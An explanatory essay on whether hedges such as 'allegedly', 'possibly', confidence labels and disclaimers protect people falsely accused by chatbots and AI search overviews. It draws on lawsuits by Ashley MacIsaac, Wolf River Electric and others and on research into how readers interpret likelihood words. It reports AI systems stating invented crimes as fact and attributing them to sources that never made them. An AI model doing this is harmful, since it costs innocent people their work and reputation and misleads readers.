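# Does Hedged Language Protect Against AI-Generated Accusations About Real People?

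## False accusations by chatbots and the four kinds of hedge

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes falsely accuse real, identifiable people of criminal or shameful acts. They run on language models, programs that write by predicting one word after another, and the companies that make them acknowledge that the text can be wrong. To limit the harm, the companies rely partly on hedges, meaning any wording that weakens a claim or marks it as unproven. An answer may contain "allegedly" or "possibly", and a line such as "AI can make mistakes" often appears underneath. How much hedges protect the accused is now a practical question, because people have begun to lose work over false accusations by AI systems.

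Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, was due to play on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The concert was cancelled after people in the community saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google's language model writes above the ordinary search results, that falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to his lawyers, in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), the organisers made the decision after community members complained about the booking. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that it was made by the band council, which governs the community. MacIsaac learned of the overview only when the First Nation confronted him with it.

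The best evidence that the overview caused the cancellation is a public apology from the First Nation that cancelled, which Godin quoted at length. The First Nation wrote that its decisions rested on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". The admission embarrassed the council but also moved some of the blame to Google.

According to MacIsaac and his lawyers, the overview stated the convictions as fact, without a word like "allegedly". In May 2026 the National Post found that many overviews ended with the line "AI responses may include mistakes." Neither Godin nor The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) mentions such a line on the December overview, so it is plausible but not established that the council saw one. MacIsaac thinks it would have made no difference: "Small disclaimers aren't what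 people see when you type in a name".

The false statement disappeared from the overview within days, and the First Nation apologised. MacIsaac still had other dates to play, and he recalled in rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) that he feared for his "own safety going on stage". Accounts conflict on whether Google apologised. MacIsaac told the Canadian Press in December that it had, but his lawyers stated in the claim they filed in February 2026 that it never had. He sought $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that he ended the suit with a notice filed on 29 July, before any judge had ruled on the merits.

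### Wolf River Electric and Brian Hood

Two other incidents differ from MacIsaac's in how the systems worded the accusation and in what readers did about it.

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. On 2 September 2024 its employees found that a Google search returned an overview falsely stating that, "according to recent news reports", the company was facing a suit from the state's Attorney General over "allegations of deceptive sales practices". The Attorney General had never sued it. The overview's sentence contains two hedges, because it attributes the claim to news reports and describes the misconduct as alleged. Neither hedge had any basis. According to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), none of the four sources that Google linked reports a suit against the company. The sources are a newspaper article, a customer review, a radio station's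 news item and a press release by the Attorney General. The press release lists ten parties to a real suit over solar sales, and Wolf River is not among them.

Other searches brought up other versions, some with no hedge. One dated the imaginary suit to 2022, another to March 2024. Several ended by advising dissatisfied customers to contact the Attorney General. A notice read, "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." But Wolf River Electric (2025) alleged in its complaint against Google that readers could see the notice only after clicking "Show more".

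The company documented in unusual detail what readers did. On 3 March 2025 a customer ended a $39,680 contract and referred to lawsuits he had found on Google. Two days later another customer asked about the same claims. The chief executive explained that they were false, but the customer still ended a $150,000 contract. A non-profit organisation then withdrew from projects worth about $174,000. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* puts the total value of the terminated contracts at $388,000. The chief executive also says in the article that competitors raised the invented lawsuit in their sales talks. The figures come from one party and no court has tested them, but they include contract numbers and dates.

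Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes that four of the company's officers later joined the suit because, if the exhibits are accurate, some overviews had named them. Google told the press that it had "acted quickly to fix it", but a search on 11 November 2025 still returned the false statement that the Attorney General was suing the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The court has not yet considered the merits. In January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

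The Australian case is older, from the first months of public chatbots. Brian Hood, mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, had helped to expose a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. In early 2023 ChatGPT's answers falsely described him as a culprit who had pleaded guilty, been convicted and been sentenced to prison. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him about the answers. The answers stated these claims without hedging, and the only hedge was a notice elsewhere on the website that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Hood told Sands (2023), in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, that there was "a massive difference" between getting a few things wrong and concocting harmful material with no basis.

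Hood's lawyers demanded a correction and prepared to sue, but by February 2024 he had decided against suing. Wilding (2024) gives the reasons. A suit against an American company would be hard to fight, and Hood would have had to prove that the answers reached people other than the person who typed each question. The newer version, ChatGPT 4, no longer produced the error, and press coverage of the dispute had partly repaired his reputation.

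More hedging did not consistently go with less harm in these incidents. The overview about Wolf River had the most hedged wording of the three and drove away customers, while nobody seems to have turned against Hood because of the unhedged answers about him. Three cases are too few to establish what hedges do. Wolf River could document its losses partly because it had contracts to lose, and Hood's readers apparently knew him well enough to be surprised.

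### How the errors arise

A false statement that a language model produces without support in its sources is a hallucination. The incidents show three routes to one.

Models sometimes invent accusations because they are trained to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may be false. PPC Land compares models to students whose teachers reward guessing and give nothing for admitting ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a student with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. A model trained under such scoring learns to answer even when it is likely to be wrong. Models can also invent evidence. Sands recounts how ChatGPT produced a false harassment story about a law professor and cited a Washington Post article that had never existed.

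The model combined MacIsaac's biography with that of a man with criminal convictions who shared his surname and lived in Atlantic Canada. An overview draws on web pages that match the words of a search, and a shared surname and region can be enough to bring up pages about both men. A person reading the same pages would probably have noticed that the fiddler and the convict had different first names or home towns. Anyone who shares a name with a criminal runs this risk, and most such people have no press coverage to correct the record.

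The Wolf River error looks like a misreading of sources. The pages described real suits by the Attorney General against real solar companies, and the model wrongly included Wolf River among the defendants. One exhibit in the court file is a printout of a search for the company's name together with "sued by attorney general". The results include the Attorney General's March 2024 press release on a suit against solar lenders. Under it, Google's search engine had added "Missing: wolf river", meaning that the name did not appear on the page. The complaint alleges that the overview for that same search nonetheless falsely named Wolf River as a defendant in the suit. The search itself may have contributed. The query "wolf river electric lawsuit" implies that a lawsuit exists, and Google's autocomplete was offering that phrase to people who had typed only the company's name.

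The routes overlap. The answers about Hood described a real scandal in which he had a part, but they gave him the wrong role and invented a criminal sentence.

The cause of a false accusation affects whether it is hedged, because a hedge on a particular claim can appear only where something prompts it. When a model confuses two people, nothing prompts one. The pages about the convicted man may all be accurate, and his convictions are a matter of court record, so a careful summary of those pages would have no reason to include "allegedly". The error is in attributing the convictions to the other man, which the model does without marking the attribution as uncertain. A general notice is the only common hedge that covers such errors, and this is the best argument for having one.

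### One accusation written four ways

Hedges differ in which parts of an accusation they leave intact. A writer can soften an accusation such as "Odile Farnwick stole from the rowing club" in four main ways. Both the club and Farnwick, its treasurer, are invented.

| Kind of hedge | Wording | What the writer asserts | If Farnwick took nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution hedge | "Odile Farnwick allegedly stole from the rowing club." | Somebody has accused her of theft. | The sentence is still true, provided somebody did accuse her. |
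| Likelihood word | "Odile Farnwick possibly stole from the rowing club." | There is some chance that she stole. | The sentence may have been fair on the evidence, since possible things often turn out not to have happened. |
| Confidence label | "Odile Farnwick stole from the rowing club (low confidence)." | She stole, and the evidence for that judgment is weak. | The judgment is false. The label was fair. |
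| General disclaimer | "Odile Farnwick stole from the rowing club." At the foot of the page: "AI can make mistakes." | She stole, and the system that wrote this sometimes errs. | The accusation is false. The notice is true. |

An attribution hedge attributes the claim to someone else. "Allegedly" leaves the accuser unnamed, while "according to the club's auditor" names one the reader could contact. Either way, the writer takes no position on the theft. But the sentence now also claims that an accuser exists, and a language model can get that wrong too. This happened to Wolf River, where the "recent news reports" cited did not contain the accusation. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, has a similar complaint before a federal court in Illinois. He alleges that an overview in May 2025 cited Wikipedia for the false statement that he was serving a life sentence,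 and that the Wikipedia article did not say this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) covers the suit, whose allegations Keene has yet to prove. When the source never made the claim, an attribution hedge is worse than no hedge, because a reader can reasonably take "according to Wikipedia" as a sign that someone checked.

A likelihood word such as "possibly" expresses how probable the writer thinks the theft is, and it can be used even if no one has accused the person. Readers have to turn the word into a rough probability themselves, because nothing else in the sentence indicates one.

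A confidence label describes the evidence behind a claim, not how probable the claim is. Someone tossing a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is one half. After hearing a single rumour about Farnwick, someone might also put the chance of theft at one half, but with hardly any confidence in that estimate. In the table, the label appears in brackets after an unhedged "stole", so a reader who skips the brackets sees an unqualified accusation.

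A general disclaimer does not change the accusation. It applies equally to the sentence about the theft and to the true sentence that Farnwick is the treasurer, so the reader cannot use it to tell which of the two to doubt.

The incidents also support the table's grouping of the hedges. "Allegedly" and "possibly" are part of the sentence and change what it asserts. A confidence label or a general disclaimer appears next to the assertion but leaves it unchanged, so a reader, a designer or a "Show more" button can separate the two.

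### What a hedge might protect

People who argue about disclaimers often have different kinds of protection in mind. There are at least four kinds, and a hedge may provide one without the others.

One thing a hedge might change is the reader's belief. It works in this sense if people who read "Farnwick allegedly stole" think she is less likely to have stolen than people who read "Farnwick stole." Most discussion covers only belief, probably because that is what a hedge most obviously addresses.

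Another is the reader's impression of the person, meaning how far the reader likes, trusts or judges them, whatever the reader concludes about the claim. MacIsaac's fear on stage was about this as much as about whether people believed the claim. He could not know who in the hall had read the overview, who had read the correction, and who only connected his name with something unpleasant. Corrections can add to the same association. The National Post found that by May 2026, overviews on searches for MacIsaac's name mentioned the removed errors, so people who had never seen the false claim could learn of it from a denial.

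Readers can sensibly act on an accusation without believing it. Suppose a homeowner has a $150,000 quotation for solar panels, and a well-hedged overview leaves only a 5% suspicion that the installer cheats. If cheating would cost the homeowner half the price, the expected loss is 0.05 × $75,000, or $3,750. A rival whose quotation is up to $3,750 higher is now the better buy. The customer who left after the chief executive's explanation may have reasoned this way. A council deciding whether a man should perform in its community is in a similar position, because it can easily cancel the performance but can't easily undo the mistake of letting him perform. This suggests that hedges protect the accused least when readers have other options, though the numbers here are only an illustration.

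The last is the maker's legal position. A company may hope that a notice helps it in court even if no reader ever acts on it, and support for that hope is mixed. When Google answered Wolf River's complaint in April 2025, its listed defences included the First Amendment and the statute that shields websites from liability for what others post, but not the notice under "Show more". But a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a case where the one reader of a false claim had not believed it. A notice can also make a company's defence harder. MacIsaac's lawyers pleaded that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that its overviews could be untrue, and a company that prints a warning under every answer will find that difficult to deny.

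### The conditions a hedge must meet

For the accused person, only readers' beliefs, impressions and actions matter. A hedge protects that person only if it is attached to the false claim and the reader understands it, acts on it by checking the claim or holding back, and keeps it when passing the claim on.

Each condition can fail separately, and at least two plainly failed in these incidents. Attachment failed in Hood's case, where the accusation appeared in one place and the notice in another, and in Wolf River's wherever the notice was behind a button. The last condition failed on 27 February 2025, when someone on Reddit falsely wrote that Wolf River was "also being sued by the MN attorney general", dropping both "recent news reports" and "allegations". The company attributes the comment to Google's overviews, which fits the dates, although the commenter named no source. By 5 March the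 comment appeared on Google's results page for searches about the supposed suit. People and language models could now find the claim without the two hedges and the buried notice that Google had first displayed with it.

Understanding and action are harder to judge from incidents. Nobody recorded how the band council in Nova Scotia or the solar customers in Minnesota interpreted the wording they read, and finding out would take experiments.

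All four conditions must hold, so a hedge can often fail even if each condition usually holds. If each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The true rates are surely different and vary with the kind of hedge. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, since a reader who understands a hedge well is probably also more likely to repeat it. The last condition doesn't apply when a reader tells nobody. Even so, showing that readers understand a hedge establishes only one of the four conditions.

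A reasonable counterargument is that prosecutors and newspapers do make some of these accusations, and a system that left them out would keep useful information from voters, employers and customers. When a prosecutor has made the accusation, "the prosecutor alleges" is accurate. The conditions matter most when no prosecutor or newspaper made the accusation, or when they made it about somebody else.

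## What readers take "possibly" and "likely" to mean

Likelihood words are the easiest hedges to test for understanding, because a researcher can ask readers what number a word brings to mind. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence officer, asked his colleagues this in 1951, and their answers alarmed him.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March of that year, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia. In the key sentence, they called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

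Kent asked the other members of the board that had worked on the text what they had meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that one meant a 20% chance, another 80%, and the rest something in between, though all of them had agreed to the wording. That troubled him more than the chairman's misreading, because the board had already issued 28 estimates and might have disagreed about those too without noticing.

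Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of phrases and odds. Their first version had eleven phrases, which implied finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second had five, between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | | |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
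| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | | |

The table has no row for "possible". Kent wanted analysts to keep the word for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to add an adjective such as "serious". He wrote that any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, even one with three legs. In this sense, the word tells the reader of an accusation almost nothing. It is possible that any member of the rowing club, including Odile Farnwick, stole from it. But Kent knew that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%. Someone who reads in an AI answer that a person "possibly" committed fraud cannot tell whether the word means a low estimate or no estimate.

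Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the table. He called them the "poets", but admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a writer's careful distinctions. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, although American intelligence agencies later adopted official ranges. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that supported both sides. Respondents broadly agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed widely about much of the rest.

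*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews have found that individuals interpret a given word fairly consistently but differ substantially from one another. Consistent readers have little reason to suspect that the writer uses the word differently, so people rarely discover these disagreements by themselves.

### The climate panel's words

The poets' argument can be tested on any organisation that publishes definitions of its likelihood words, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. In its reports, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

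In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the words. A second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

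| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When volunteers saw the terms without the numbers, 53% of their best estimates fell outside the official ranges. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. The errors were towards the middle of the scale and were worst for the low-probability terms. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was one in three, the same as for "unlikely".

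Errors at the low end matter most for people falsely accused, because a baseless accusation should be described with a word that means low likelihood. But the experiment probably exaggerates these errors. To get enough sentences with negative words, the researchers rewrote some of the panel's sentences, and three of the six then had double negatives, such as "It is very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue". A reader who loses track of the second negative will give a high number for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "unlikely".

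The general pattern has held up in larger samples. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers interpreted the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. According to *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did.

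### Printing the number beside the word

In the Illinois experiment, printing a numerical range in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the official ranges, but only from 53% to 41%. In the multinational study, adding numbers roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the extreme phrases, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Most people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" still gave some other figure when asked what the authors meant.

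The panel's definitions caused part of the trouble. Its ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and a reader may not realise that "greater than 66%" extends to 100%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the test with the American intelligence ranges, which barely overlap. They gave 924 people, just over half of them from Australia, eight statements from intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, and another also saw the range in brackets after each word. A third could click a link to a table of definitions, and a fourth could hover over the word to see the range.

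The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% for words alone and 66% with brackets. It was only 39% with the link and 40% with the mouse-over, mainly because few people used them. About half never opened the definitions, although the instructions mentioned them. Those who clicked on the link did so for about two of the eight statements.

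Half the volunteers in an experiment about the meaning of words did not look up a definition. They had more reason to do so than a homeowner comparing solar installers has to expand the notice that Google placed behind "Show more" in the Wolf River case.

The original scoring penalized readers who gave a narrower range than the official one. The official range for "likely" is 55–80%, so someone who answered 60–75% scored only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data without this penalty. Average scores rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for words with numbers in brackets, which remained well ahead of the other formats. The advantage of visible numbers therefore doesn't depend on the scoring, but words alone work less badly than the first figures suggested.

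When a forecast gives a numerical range, a probability word may be unnecessary. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports a separate experiment in which 1,202 people read a forecast about a group of threatened civilians. The forecast contained a word, a numerical range or both. The range alone worked as well as the range with the word, and both worked better than the word alone. The order of the word and the number can also matter. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people read "unlikely [20% chance]" much as they read "unlikely", while "20% chance [unlikely]" brought their answers closer to 20%.

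Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people giving a probability preferred words and people receiving one preferred numbers. They also mention that writers may prefer words because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong.

Accusations give a better reason for caution. The climate panel had a range in mind before it chose a word, but a language model that has confused two people with the same surname may have no meaningful estimate of the chance that the fiddler is a criminal. Printing "5%" beside such a claim would make it easier to understand but no better founded. Whether a chatbot's stated certainty matches its accuracy is a separate question.

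### Words that direct attention

Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead readers to different decisions. "There is some possibility that Farnwick stole" makes readers think about the theft and reasons to believe it happened, while "It is quite uncertain whether Farnwick stole" makes them think about the chance that she did not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality. They sort phrases into positive ones, such as "probable" and "possible", and negative ones, such as "not certain" and "doubtful" (Teigen and Brun, 2003).

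Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group read that there was "some possibility" a medical treatment would help, and another read that its effect was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the first wording. A control group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability, so a difference in perceived odds cannot easily explain the difference in decisions.

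If the effect carries over to accusations, "possibly" is a poor choice for protecting the person accused. A council reading that a performer is "possibly" an offender would focus on the offence, while "it is doubtful that he is an offender" would direct its attention elsewhere, even at the same odds. However, in Wintle's experiment, readers' best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" (about 13). A writer who switches to negative words may therefore get a more favourable average reading but also more readers who take the phrase in an unexpected way.

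There is little evidence on how readers interpret these words when they describe people. Teigen and Brun found that readers rate positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome is good, such as a speaker's own success. Mandel and Irwin cite a study in which an expert assessed whether a defendant was fit to plead, meaning mentally able to take part in a trial. People distinguished "probable" from "improbable" more sharply when the expert wrote about fitness than about unfitness. This suggests that framing affects how people read likelihood words about a defendant, but none of these experiments asked readers to judge whether someone had done wrong.

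### Doubt that sounds like tact

A friend who says "you're possibly wrong there" is usually sure you're wrong and says "possibly" to be polite. A reader who takes a hedged accusation the same way will assume the writer is sure of it, so the hedge does little to protect the accused.

In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine a family doctor telling them they would "possibly" soon suffer from insomnia, and also that they would "possibly" soon go deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in the population. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers took the best match as each person's reading of "possibly". Participants also said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact.

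Participants put the chance of insomnia at 59% on average and the chance of deafness at 67%. Only 17% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. Those who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness put its chance at 74%, while those who thought the doctor was unsure put it at 55%. Among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure in both warnings, the gap between insomnia and deafness disappeared.

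The last result is good evidence, but not proof, that tact explains why people read "possibly" as stronger when the news is graver. Participants chose their own interpretation, so someone who already thought deafness probable may have picked "tact" afterwards to explain that answer. The scale also started at 10%, which may have raised the averages.

An earlier experiment used statements closer to accusations. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, gave 112 students in Leeds neutral statements, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, and unwelcome ones, such as "You have made a big mistake". The median reading of "possibly" was 55% for neutral statements and 74% for unwelcome ones. For "probably", it was 66% and 85%.

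Speakers do soften bad news, so these readers' interpretation was reasonable. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that a newly bought used car would break down, or that the friend's shares would lose their value. In about 42% of the replies, the speaker's stated aim was to be tactful or to avoid blame for a wrong prediction. In the car scenario, 51% of the tactful speakers chose a phrase for a less than even chance, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform.

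All this research concerns bad news about the listener or the listener's property. An AI accusation usually reaches a third party. A neighbour who reads that Farnwick "possibly" stole has little reason to think the writer is sparing the neighbour's feelings, but may suspect that the writer is protecting itself. Sirota and Juanchich note that, in an earlier study, listeners thought people giving bad news mainly wanted to protect themselves. This motive fits accusations well, since a publisher afraid of a lawsuit might write "possibly" about something it is sure of. The experiments did not test whether readers attribute such motives to a chatbot or its maker, since every speaker was human.

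Readers also consider how common an event is, and grave crimes are rare. A graver accusation is therefore often less probable, which could cancel some of the effect of suspected tact. The French experiment kept its two conditions equally common to remove this influence.

### A thousand people and one word

Suppose a system describes 1,000 people as "possibly involved" in an offence. It uses "possibly" to mean a 5% chance and is calibrated, so 50 of them were involved and 950 are innocent. Readers take the word to mean a 40% chance, so they would expect 400 of the people to be offenders, eight times the actual number.

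The misjudgment becomes more serious when readers act on it. Suppose all 1,000 people apply for jobs, each with a different employer, and every employer rejects any applicant whose chance of involvement seems to be above 20%. Employers who took the chance to be 5% would reject nobody. Employers who took it to be 40% would reject everybody, including the 950 innocent people. They would believe they were rejecting three innocent applicants for every two offenders, which some of them might defend, when the true ratio is 19 to 1.

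The 40% is realistic. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a synthesis of 20 older studies as its record of how people read likelihood words, and the average for "possible" is about 37%. But some people give a figure near zero and others one near 50%, and that split would change the result. If 30% of the employers took the word to mean a 5% chance and the rest took it to mean 55%, the average would still be 40%, but 700 applicants would lose the job instead of 1,000, and about 665 of them would be innocent. Which innocent applicants lost the job would depend on which employers read about them.

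### How language models read the same words

The example assumes the writer means 5%, but language models seem to attach a much higher number to the word. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven likelihood words stood for, ten times per word. The models put the words in the same order as people do and closely matched people's numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", where the models averaged about 51% and people 37%. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable".

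Taken at face value, this reverses the danger in the example. If a model writes "possibly" for a chance of about one half and the reader takes it to mean 37%, the reader is less suspicious than the model's estimate warrants. But the researchers showed the models single words, with no claim attached. A model writing about a real person may use "possibly" because a source did, or because its training rewarded cautious phrasing, without estimating a probability. The human figures also come from studies done decades ago, and usage may have changed since.

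In a second test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that fit it, and then separately asked the same model what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was within 15. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than a model would do by answering 50 every time. When such a model converts a probability to a word and back, the result may be very different from the original.

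Models assign a higher probability to the same likelihood word when they already treat the statement it qualifies as true, according to earlier work by Belem and colleagues that Petridis and colleagues describe. People do this too, but much less. A model that strongly associates a person with a scandal, as ChatGPT did with the whistleblower Brian Hood, could therefore take "possibly" to mean a higher probability of guilt than a human reader of the same page would.

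## What "low confidence" means to analysts and to the public

"Possibly" expresses a probability, though writers and readers often disagree on how high. "Low confidence" instead describes the quality of the evidence, and people who don't read intelligence reports for a living have little reason to know that.

Suppose £2,000 is missing from the rowing club's cash box. Only two people have a key, and an anonymous letter blames one of them, the fictional treasurer Odile Farnwick. A committee member puts the chance that she took the money at 70%, but has low confidence in that estimate because nobody knows who wrote the letter and nobody has checked the bank records. At a second club, an auditor has gone through five years of accounts and found one payment without a receipt. The auditor puts the chance that that club's treasurer stole money at 10%, with high confidence.

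The 70% estimate may change on Friday, when the bank will send its records. If they show a £2,000 deposit, the estimate might fall to 5%, and if they don't, it might rise to 95%. The 70% already allows for both outcomes, since a 72% chance of 95% and a 28% chance of 5% average out at about 70%. At the second club no document is outstanding, so the 10% will probably stay near 10%. The first committee therefore has a strong reason to wait before acting, and the second has little. Analysts report confidence as well as likelihood because likelihood alone doesn't show this difference.

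Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) separate three things that "confidence" can mean: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the estimate, and how far new information could move it. The committee member could fairly answer "low" on all three, but in other cases the answers may differ. A forecast of the club's next election may rest on an excellent survey of the members and still change completely when a new candidate stands. A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell which of the three it describes.

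An analyst who has "low confidence that he did it" thinks he did it, but bases that judgment on poor evidence. In everyday English, the same phrase means that the speaker thinks he probably did not. One reader may therefore put the chance that he did it at 70% and another at 20%. The everyday reading is kinder to an accused person, but harsher when the judgment is favourable. An analyst who has "low confidence that she is innocent" thinks she is innocent, though on thin evidence, but to most people the phrase would sound like an accusation.

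### The American and British rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets their rules for expressing uncertainty in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts seven ranges of likelihood, with two interchangeable sets of terms. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) publishes a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

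| American terms | Chance | British term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
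| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales look alike but can give opposite impressions of the same person. An American report would call a 40% chance that someone committed a crime "unlikely", which directs attention to the person's innocence. A British report would call it "a realistic possibility", which directs attention to the crime.

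The directive is much vaguer about confidence. Analysts may base it on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low". One published definition comes from ODNI's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of the country's nuclear programme. There, low confidence generally means that "the information's credibility and/or plausibility is questionable", that the information is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

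The same estimate says that analysts "assess with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. A reader could easily take the two hedges as one and conclude that the import was doubtful, when the analysts thought it more likely than not. To prevent this confusion, Directive 203 now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may not write "We assess with low confidence that Farnwick probably stole" but may write "Farnwick probably stole. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on an anonymous letter."

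Putting the confidence label in a separate sentence makes the judgment clearer but also easier to quote without the label, and the judgment alone will read as a complete accusation.

ODNI hasn't changed the rule recently. As of August 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community's web page on the standards lists approvals in January 2015 and June 2023 and none in 2025 or 2026. Amendments since 2015 cover matters such as analysts' annual training and the official who hears their complaints. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues for fewer, broader categories of likelihood. He recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the directive's scale.

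British analysts must explain more when they state their confidence. They use a standard tool to rate it high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. A reader who sees a low rating should therefore know whether to distrust the sources or to expect the situation to change.

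### When weak evidence cannot support the accusation

Likelihood and confidence are separate scales, but some combinations make no sense because a near-certain judgment needs good evidence. In a research paper that ODNI released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence staff, accepts "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence. It says that pairing "almost certainly will invade" with low confidence would be nonsensical.

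For accusations, the limit can be much lower than near-certainty, because most people have not committed the crime in question. Suppose one club treasurer in 200 steals, and rumours of theft circulate about half of the thieves and a tenth of the honest treasurers. Of 2,000 treasurers, 10 steal and 5 of those attract a rumour, but so do 199 of the 1,990 honest ones. Only 5 of the 204 treasurers rumoured to steal are therefore thieves, or about 2.5%, which is "almost no chance" on the American scale.

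A system that has only the rumour and writes "Farnwick stole (low confidence)" has got the likelihood wrong, and the label doesn't correct it, because she almost certainly did not steal. If £2,000 is missing and there are only two keys, the starting chance that she stole is far higher. The same weak rumour might then leave theft more likely than not, and the label would be appropriate. A reader who sees only the accusation and the label cannot tell which case applies.

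### COVID-19 and the headlines

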